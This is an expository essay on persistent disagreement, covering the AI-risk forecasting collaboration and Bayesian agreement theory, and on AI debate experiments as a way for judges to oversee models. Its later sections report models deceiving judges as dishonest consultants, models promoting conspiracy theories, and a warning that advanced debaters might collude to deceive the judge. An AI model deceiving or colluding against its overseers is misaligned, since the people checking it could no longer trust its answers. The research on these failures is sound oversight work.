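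In April and May 2023, the institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and by video call, and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

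The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates. Nothing suggests that the groups would keep moving, but if they moved by the same amounts every eight weeks, they would need about eight months to agree, and nearly all the movement would come from the concerned group. Karger saw no evidence that even 1,000 hours of discussion would have been enough for them to agree.

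Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Understanding the argument was enough to see that it was correct in the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, but in this project people understood the opposing argument and still did not accept it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar dispute in podcast interviews, where guests who disagreed about AI extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and in what they thought would cause what.

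The project was a demanding test of persuasion because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed. People with weaker opinions might have changed their views more. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

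### Looking for a question that would settle it

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. They considered about 40, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes. They also estimated how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer was yes, and if it was no. The researchers used these numbers to calculate how much each person expected the answer to change their view.

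One crux was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1 percent. If it happened, their estimated chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

A simplified calculation shows why this question was worth little to the sceptics. A person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the sceptics' estimate has a 1 percent chance of rising from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, it must otherwise fall to about 0.09 percent. It would move by 0.9 percentage points one time in a hundred and by about 0.01 points the other 99 times, which is an average move of only 0.02 points.

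A question scores zero if neither answer would change the person's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. Her estimate would stay at 3 percent whether or not a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030.

The researchers then calculated how much answering each question could be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides. Answering one of the best questions would narrow the 22.7-point gap between the median sceptic and the median concerned participant by about 1.2 percentage points, or 5 percent.

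The institute explains that if people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if there were such a question, they would already disagree less. Someone who is very confident must also be confident that nothing will happen to change their mind. Suppose an event would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 20 percent. The sceptic can't think this event has more than a 0.5 percent chance of happening, because half a percent of 20 percent is already 0.1 percent.

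This explains the sceptics better than it explains the concerned group. Someone who puts the risk at 25 percent could consistently expect METR's findings to move them to either 5 or 45 percent, with equal chances. If METR found nothing, as the sceptics predicted, most of the gap would close. The concerned participants could have named a question like that, but apparently they did not expect anything they could learn by 2030 to reassure them that much.

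Some of the highest-scoring questions were about other people's opinions. The concerned group expected to change its views most if AI safety researchers changed their minds by 2030, while the sceptics expected to change theirs most if superforecasters did. Each group expected to be influenced much more by people like its own members than by the other group's chosen authorities.

Several surprising answers in the same direction might change someone's overall view of AI more than any one of them would, but the researchers could not ask about every combination of 40 questions. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react to the answers, and Karger knew of no good data on whether they can.

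### A thousand years instead of eighty

The two groups were much closer when the institute asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next 1,000 years. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent.

Both groups also expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. One explanation is that the sceptics foresaw many of the same dangers but thought they would take centuries to arrive.

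However, the new question covered a longer period and also included outcomes much milder than extinction. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the wider list of disasters rather than the extra 900 years. The sceptics might still think that AI is unlikely ever to kill everyone.

### Scoring the early forecasts

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. If one group had been clearly more accurate, that might have been a reason to trust its view of the more distant future. The institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

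Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The table shows the probability that each had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
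| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, though they too expected slower progress than occurred, and they did worse on climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have expected technology in general to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

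Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, as averaging the answers of several discussion groups did in the Eiffel Tower experiment, but the median still did not beat predicting that trends would continue.

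The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

This does not show that the two sides' long-run estimates are equally good. Many of the early questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so anyone who expected little change did well. Such questions can't show who would recognise the start of a sudden change. The people most and least worried about AI had also made similar short-run forecasts, so the answers could hardly favour one side. Karger compared their position to standing near the start of a curve, where a flat line and an exponential look much the same.

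More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.

### A judged debate about COVID-19

Unlike the forecasters, Saar Wilf and Peter Miller had judges to decide who was right in their debate about the origin of COVID-19. In that respect, their debate was much closer to an AI debate.

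Scott Alexander recounts that Miller and Wilf settled their $100,000 bet by debating over video in three sessions, which lasted about 15 hours in total. The judges were Will Van Treuren, who had a background in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. Both favoured Miller's case for a natural origin, as did Alexander, who followed the debate closely. Wilf paid but did not change his mind.

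So the debate could sway an informed onlooker, but it did not sway the loser. We can't tell from one debate whether Miller had the better case or was the better debater. Having two copies of the same AI model debate each other largely removes this doubt.

Wilf's complaint about how the judges had combined the two sides' numbers relates to a wider problem. When a question depends on many uncertain clues, small disagreements about each clue can multiply into a large disagreement about the answer. In the approach Wilf favoured, a person starts with some odds and multiplies them by a number for each piece of evidence, based on how much better one theory explains it than the other. Suppose two people start with the same odds and consider ten independent pieces of evidence, and the first person's number for each is twice as favourable to a natural origin as the second person's. Their final odds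 will differ by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the second person concludes that the two theories are equally likely, the first will be 99.9 percent sure of a natural origin.

The debate about prime numbers ended once the debaters settled whether 99 was prime. Here, settling one of the ten clues would remove only a tenth of the difference between the two people's odds, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their disagreement about the other nine would still leave their odds 512 times apart.

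### Philosophers after eleven years

Philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries, with few new observations that could settle them. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. Both times, about 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do, and just over half accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is entirely physical. After another eleven years of argument, the profession was no closer to a consensus on either question, although the second survey covered more departments and some philosophers may have switched in opposite directions without changing the totals.

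## Why do informed people go on disagreeing after they have argued?

In theory, the two sides of the AI-risk collaboration should have reached the same estimate. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the mathematician Robert Aumann (1976) proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly give different probabilities for the same event. Real people often do, so they must fail to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions, and explanations of lasting disagreement differ over which one.

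### The agreement theorem

The theorem is about two people who have the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before they learn anything. Each then learns something different and updates by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of whatever predicted the new information better than the alternatives did. Their new estimates are common knowledge if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. In that case the two estimates must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information.

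Common knowledge requires more than knowing what the other person thinks. In Aumann's example, a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. Maya and Leo each estimate the probability that it is in an end box, 1 or 4. Maya learns whether it is in the first two boxes or the last two. Leo learns only whether it is in box 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other gets.

A ball is in box 1. Maya learns that it is in box 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Leo learns that it is in box 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but Leo can't rule out box 3. If the ball were there, Maya would not know whether Leo's estimate was 1/3 or 1. Their estimates can therefore differ, because they are not common knowledge.

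The difference disappears if they take turns to announce their estimates.

| Announcement | What the other person learns |
|---|---|
| Maya: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this wherever the ball was |
| Leo: 1/3 | The ball is not in box 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Maya: 1/2 | The ball is not in box 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Leo: 1/2 | They agree |

Maya only repeated her estimate, but Leo changed his because she had not changed hers. They now agree on the best estimate their combined information allows, although the ball is in an end box.

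*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possibilities is finite. Agreement may take any number of rounds, and both people may repeat the same conflicting estimates until the last one. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) showed that any finite series of estimates could come from two perfectly rational people, provided that nobody contradicts someone who claims to be certain. For example, one person might say 75 percent three times while the other says 25 percent twice and then agrees.

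So a stalled debate does not prove that anyone is being irrational. But rational people stay deadlocked for long only when information is divided between them in a special way. The 1982 paper shows that an exact estimate almost always reveals so much about what a person knows that the two agree after one step. Real people tend to give rounded estimates, which reveal less.

People can also agree without pooling what they know. Suppose Maya and Leo each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the results match. Each puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, so they agree immediately, but they would have learned the answer if they had told each other their results. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) identifies a condition under which agreement brings people close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their information. Roughly, each piece of information must be worth less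 the more a person already knows. The coins break this condition because neither result is useful without the other.

### How much talking it should take

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that two people with the same prior can very probably come within ε of each other after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Agreeing within 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 bits, and agreeing within one point takes on the order of 10,000, however much the two people know. Aaronson had suspected that honest people disagree because a full exchange would take too long, but his result counts against that explanation.

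Reasoning is harder than exchanging messages. Aaronson also gave a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the gap allowed between their probabilities. For a gap of 10 percentage points, 1/ε⁶ is already a million, and he admitted that the procedure was impractical. Agreeing on what to do can also take longer than agreeing on a probability. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when two agents tell each other which action they think is best, they may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in simple games.

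Aaronson used an example to show how far real arguments are from the theory. Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. In a real argument, Alice would be pleased if Bob went up to 15 percent. If they meet the theorem's conditions, however, she should expect his next estimate to be 90 percent on average. It might be 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether it will be above or below 90. If she could, she should already have moved her own estimate in that direction.

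### Which condition fails?

The forecasters in the AI-risk collaboration understood each other's arguments but still disagreed. They may have had different priors, updated badly, or suspected each other of updating badly.

Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that Aumann's proof also assumes it is common knowledge between the two people that they share a prior and that each updates correctly. Two people who reason perfectly may therefore go on disagreeing if one suspects the other is biased. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors.

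Aaronson attributed lasting disagreement to people lacking a common prior. He wrote that when five-year-olds go to Sunday school, the lessons partly create their prior rather than update a shared prior about all possible religions.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson concluded, more harshly, that most disagreement is not honest. In Econlib's summary of their argument, a person's opinion sums up everything that person knows, so an honest listener should give it a lot of weight. Different priors don't obviously excuse the listener from doing so. If Alice knows that she would hold the opposite opinion had she been born with different genes, she has little reason to trust her own. Aaronson replied that people can calculate what they would believe from someone else's starting point without being able to adopt that starting point. This explains why people fail to agree, but it does not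 show that they are right to keep their own views.

### From 0.1 percent to 25 percent

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to close a large gap. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The number in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. When the AI-risk collaboration began, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10 percent, or odds of 1 to 999. The median concerned participant put it at 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3. To get from the first estimate to the second, a sceptic would need evidence that is 333 times (999 ÷ 3) as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics actually moved to 0.12 percent, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

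Suppose a concerned participant presents eight facts to a sceptic who starts at a probability of 0.10 percent. The sceptic's conclusion should depend on how much each fact counts and whether the facts are independent.

| How the sceptic reads the eight facts | Combined likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and all are independent | 256 | 20% |
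| Each is twice as likely, but all eight follow from a single observation | 2 | 0.2% |
| Each is only 1.1 times as likely, and all are independent | 2.1 | 0.2% |

The concerned participant may believe she has nearly proved her case, while the sceptic believes she has hardly begun. More facts of the same kind would not bring them closer. After 16 independent facts, someone who gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 will be at 98 percent, and someone who gives each a ratio of 1.1 will be at 0.5 percent. People who disagree about what counts as evidence can argue for months and move further apart, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

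### Different precedents and long arguments

The two sides of the AI-risk collaboration weighed the same facts differently. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a rapid extinction is therefore unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world. They thought a more intelligent species is often fatal to less intelligent ones. Both groups reasoned from real events, but nobody has a rule for deciding which events AI most resembles.

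Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared podcast interviews with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI in the long run. The two agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. But LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that there would be no second chance to develop one after an extinction. In another pair of interviews, about AI companions, the guests even accepted the same measurements, but one doubted that relief from loneliness counts as real if it comes from an artificial partner, which further measurements could not settle.

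The forecasters also differed in how much they trusted long arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This can change the conclusion a lot, because doubts about the steps add up, as in the long physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped.

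Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. One reader of the institute's announcement thought the concerned group had little choice but to use more premises, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, whereas people who expect no break can point to the past. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

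### Reading evidence like an advocate

People may also weigh evidence differently because of the conclusion they want to reach. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to students who supported or opposed it. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers varied which method supported deterrence and which did not.

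Both groups of students found the study that agreed with them more convincing, whichever method it used. Psychologists call this way of reading evidence biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups also said they held their original opinions more strongly.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A student with good grounds for thinking that the death penalty deters murder also has grounds for suspecting a mistake in a study that found no effect. But if she dismisses that study because of her opinion, she can't then count another study that did find an effect as new support for the opinion, because she used the opinion to choose between the two studies.

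The students' move to the extremes may not be typical. They estimated how much their own opinions had changed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally changed their views in the direction of the evidence they read. Biased reading may therefore slow agreement more often than it increases disagreement.

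In 2011, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed the argumentative theory to explain why people reason in this one-sided way. They argued that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments. If they are right, people should be good at finding reasons for what they already think and bad at finding reasons against it. They should also be more demanding about other people's arguments than about their own, but accept the good ones.

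This fits the results of the card and marriage puzzles. It fits the AI-risk collaboration less well, but arguments about AI risk can only make an answer more or less likely, so a critical reader can always find a step to doubt.

### Whom people trust

The forecasters expected to change their views more if their own peers did. This could be group loyalty or a sensible use of expertise, since people usually have more reason to trust the judgement of those whose methods they know. Personal stakes are also hard to separate from honest belief. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that if AI-safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1 to 2 percent. That might bias the researchers, but it does not show that they are wrong.

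An experiment gives clearer evidence that trust matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased.

Strong enough evidence would overcome most of these differences. Suppose researchers observed something 100,000 times more likely if an AI catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and both sides accepted that figure. Someone who began at 0.10 percent would rise to 99 percent, and someone who began at 25 percent would rise to almost 100 percent. Without such an observation, people's estimates stay close to where they began, so their starting assumptions, reading habits and friends matter much more.

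### Would a better arguer help?

People may also keep disagreeing because their opponents argue badly. A person who tries to talk a friend out of a conspiracy theory often knows less about it than the friend. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether a better-informed opponent would be more persuasive. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to each person's evidence over three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about something else.

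On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, belief had not significantly recovered after two months. The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards; in the first study, 27 percent had fallen below the middle of the scale.

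In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for including participants and that the public data contained extra rows. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with complete before-and-after ratings from 2,044 people. Belief still fell by about 20 percent of its starting level. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

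Other studies have found similar effects. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found one for beliefs closely tied to prejudice. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), conversations with a model made Republicans less confident that fraud had affected the 2020 election, and the strongest believers changed the most. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to the facts they had raised.

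People do not seem to have changed their minds simply because they trust machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, a separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), concluded that chatbots succeed even though people see them as AI.

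These results count against the idea that people with strong beliefs ignore evidence. Many of them had apparently never heard a good answer to their own reasons. But a well-informed opponent helps most where good answers exist, and there is plenty of published evidence about old conspiracy theories, so new ones are a harder test. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when much about the attack was still unclear. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in theories that are still emerging. Even when a theory is new, a chatbot can point out that there is no evidence for it, which is easier than estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

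A good arguer can also mislead people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 people, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the models that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than those that argued against one. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

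In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger study of political persuasion, in which almost 77,000 people took part and 19 models argued about 707 issues. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people, since a model that produces more facts may simply get more of them wrong. But people who are persuaded by a lot of apparent evidence can be talked into a mistake as well as out of one, unless they can check what they hear. In all these conversations, as in consultancy, a single model made its case with no opponent to look for its false claims.

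## Do debates help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

Researchers have tested what an opponent adds by giving two debaters a story that the judge has not read. They usually take their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science fiction stories. The question writers for *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) had read each text in full. Readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, while people with enough time got 93.5 percent right. The questions have an answer key, but skimming isn't enough to find the answers, and general knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction.

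### Why did Pashkov sell the guns?

One question Michael and colleagues used is about "The Cool War", a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to Cuban agents. The judge had to decide whether Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans or wanted to blame the Cubans for a scheme of his own, which was the correct answer.

The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer a 30 percent chance. The honest debater explained how the sale fitted Pashkov's plan, and the judge raised that to 60 percent. The honest debater then quoted a later scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99 percent, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not disputed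 it. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and the judge did not reach the correct one.

Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could have invented a different plot, and the judge would have had no way to find out.

### Written arguments that did not help

In the first experiments, people wrote the arguments in advance. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to defend assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents for each judge they convinced of a correct answer and 50 cents for each they convinced of an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

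The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time. They answered some questions with only the story, some with both writers' quotations as well, and some with the quotations and the arguments. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they got 68 percent right with the story alone. The quotations raised this to 73 percent, but adding the arguments did not improve it further (72 percent). In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

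In the earlier experiment, the writers had not replied to each other, which might be why their arguments did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 75 percent of the time with the story and the quotations, and 72 percent of the time when they also read both rounds of argument. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

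### Live debates between people

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge completely. Their debaters answered each other and the judge, who decided when to end the debate. They ran the same procedure with people and with GPT-4 as debaters, so their study allows the most direct comparison of the two.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy after a debate | Judge's accuracy after a consultancy |
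|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Only the ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant, and it was close to the threshold (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, having an opponent made no detectable difference.

One reason is that GPT-4 was a poor liar. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, while dishonest GPT-4 consultants did so only 13 percent of the time. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 was honest than when it was dishonest, perhaps because they could catch a clumsy lie but could never be sure that an honest consultant was telling the truth. Judges also learned to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, which sometimes gave away the correct answer.

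GPT-4 was also worse than people at using the story. In debates it quoted about a third as much new material per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3 percent for people. Under the study's scoring rule, which deducts points for extra rounds, a judge who stayed at 50–50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges of human debates did better than that, averaging −0.89, but judges in the other three conditions did worse, averaging between −1.16 and −1.24.

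The judges' mistakes help explain how an opponent contributes. In 52 percent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46 percent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expected accuracy to rise with more skilled debaters, though they acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too.

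### Debates between models

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from models. In the main test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
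|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

For model judges, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap in accuracy between guessing and reading the whole story. People judged more accurately than models did, and their confidence helped predict whether they were right. They were at least 75 percent sure on 65 percent of the questions, and they got 94 percent of those right. An overseer could accept those verdicts and check the rest further.

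Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after these model debates and 84 percent after the earlier human debates. The two studies used different judges, questions and rules, so the difference doesn't show that the models argued better than the students.

### Why the results changed

Michael and colleagues suggested several reasons why their debates helped when the 2022 debates had not. Their judges could ask questions but could not look at the story, and their debaters always had to expect another rebuttal.

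Judges' accuracy probably didn't depend on being able to question the debaters. Khan and colleagues found that people who read a finished debate were as accurate as people who could ask questions. More rounds of debate didn't help AI judges either, and weaker AI judges became less accurate after the second round.

The judge's access to the story and the choice of comparison probably mattered more. In 2022, judges who ignored the arguments could still search the story, and the comparison group already had both sides' quotations. In the later experiments, judges in the comparison groups had no quotations, or only those that a single consultant had chosen. The results are therefore compatible, because quotations from both sides can help a judge even if the arguments around them add nothing.

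Stronger debaters also explain some of the change. Judges gained nothing from debates between GPT-4 models in 2023 but a good deal from debates between GPT-4 Turbo models whose arguments had gone through a selection process.

### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Choosing arguments for their persuasiveness led judges to the truth, even though the model that chose them had not read the story. This may seem odd, since in Hackenburg's experiments on political persuasion, making models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

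Khan and colleagues set 20 debaters against each other and gave each two chess-style ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. Debaters had a higher rating when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When two copies of a model debate, an advantage of 100 points means the correct side wins 64 percent of the time, and an advantage of 200 points means it wins 76 percent of the time.

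The quotations probably explain much of this. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations, and the stronger debaters used more and longer ones. Selecting the most persuasive arguments therefore tended to select the best-supported ones, and a story usually contains more support for the correct answer.

By contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because consultants defending incorrect answers improved more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggested that models trained to be honest already defend correct answers well, so they have more to gain from practice at defending incorrect ones. Unlike a debater, a consultant has no opponent who can exploit a misleading argument.

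Khan and colleagues did not test how far the pattern continues. Choosing from 32 versions instead of 16 brought no further gain. Their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by using the most plausible wrong answers. They said it was unclear whether debate would work with models that were willing to deceive.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, later varied the strength of both debaters and judges on several tests, including QuALITY. They found signs that a judge specialised in oversight could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters. But they assumed the debaters would really oppose each other, and warned that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

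### Finding the evidence or judging it

The main criticism of these experiments is that the debaters may only be helping the judge find the right passages. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how models handle long texts, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from checking claims better.

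Khan and colleagues provided some of the strongest evidence for this criticism themselves. They ran debates in which the debating models could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Human judges in 2022 had also done no better when they saw arguments as well as quotations.

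Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after human debates than after human consultancies, even though debaters revealed an average of only 3.5 percent of the story and consultants revealed 5.8 percent. So the amount of evidence doesn't explain the difference. Michael and colleagues thought debate helped because a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. But the passages debaters revealed may also have been more useful, since one debater always had a reason to quote what a dishonest consultant would leave out. The study didn't test judges who saw only the quotations, so it can't separate these explanations.

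The debate about Pashkov suggests that argument can sometimes matter. Each side had a genuine quotation, and the honest debater had to explain that one scene came later and changed the meaning of the other. A judge with only the quotations might have worked this out, but might also have taken Pashkov's remark to the Cubans at face value.

Getting evidence to the judge is useful even if the judge reasons no better. Groups often fail at hidden-profile tasks, in which members hold different facts, because nobody mentions the decisive ones, and a supervisor can't read every document that an AI system has used. But the evidence only helps if it comes from a record the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to debates where debaters can present verified evidence. They did not know whether the method would work for a scientific question that depends on a large literature,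 or for things a model has learned but can't trace to a source.

The experiments also give the debaters only one advantage over the judge. On QuALITY, they have read the story, but a future model might also reason better than its supervisor. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, told Quanta Magazine that researchers need to ask in what respect the debaters know more (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but had mixed results on other tasks. Partly for this reason, Elasky et al. and Carro et al. designed their 2026 experiments without a hidden text.

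### Was consultancy too weak an opponent?

The comparison with consultancy has a separate problem. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in Khan's study chose the consultant's answer about 90 percent of the time. A judge who always chooses the consultant's answer will be right exactly half the time if the experimenters assign wrong answers to half of the consultants, however honest the consultants would be if they could choose which answer to defend.

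Suppose a judge accepts 94 percent of the arguments for correct answers and 86 percent of those for incorrect ones. These invented figures give the 90 percent average acceptance rate that Michael described and the 54 percent accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured. Such a judge's accuracy depends mostly on which side the consultant takes.

| How often the consultant defends the correct answer | Judge's accuracy |
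|---|---|
| 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 54% |
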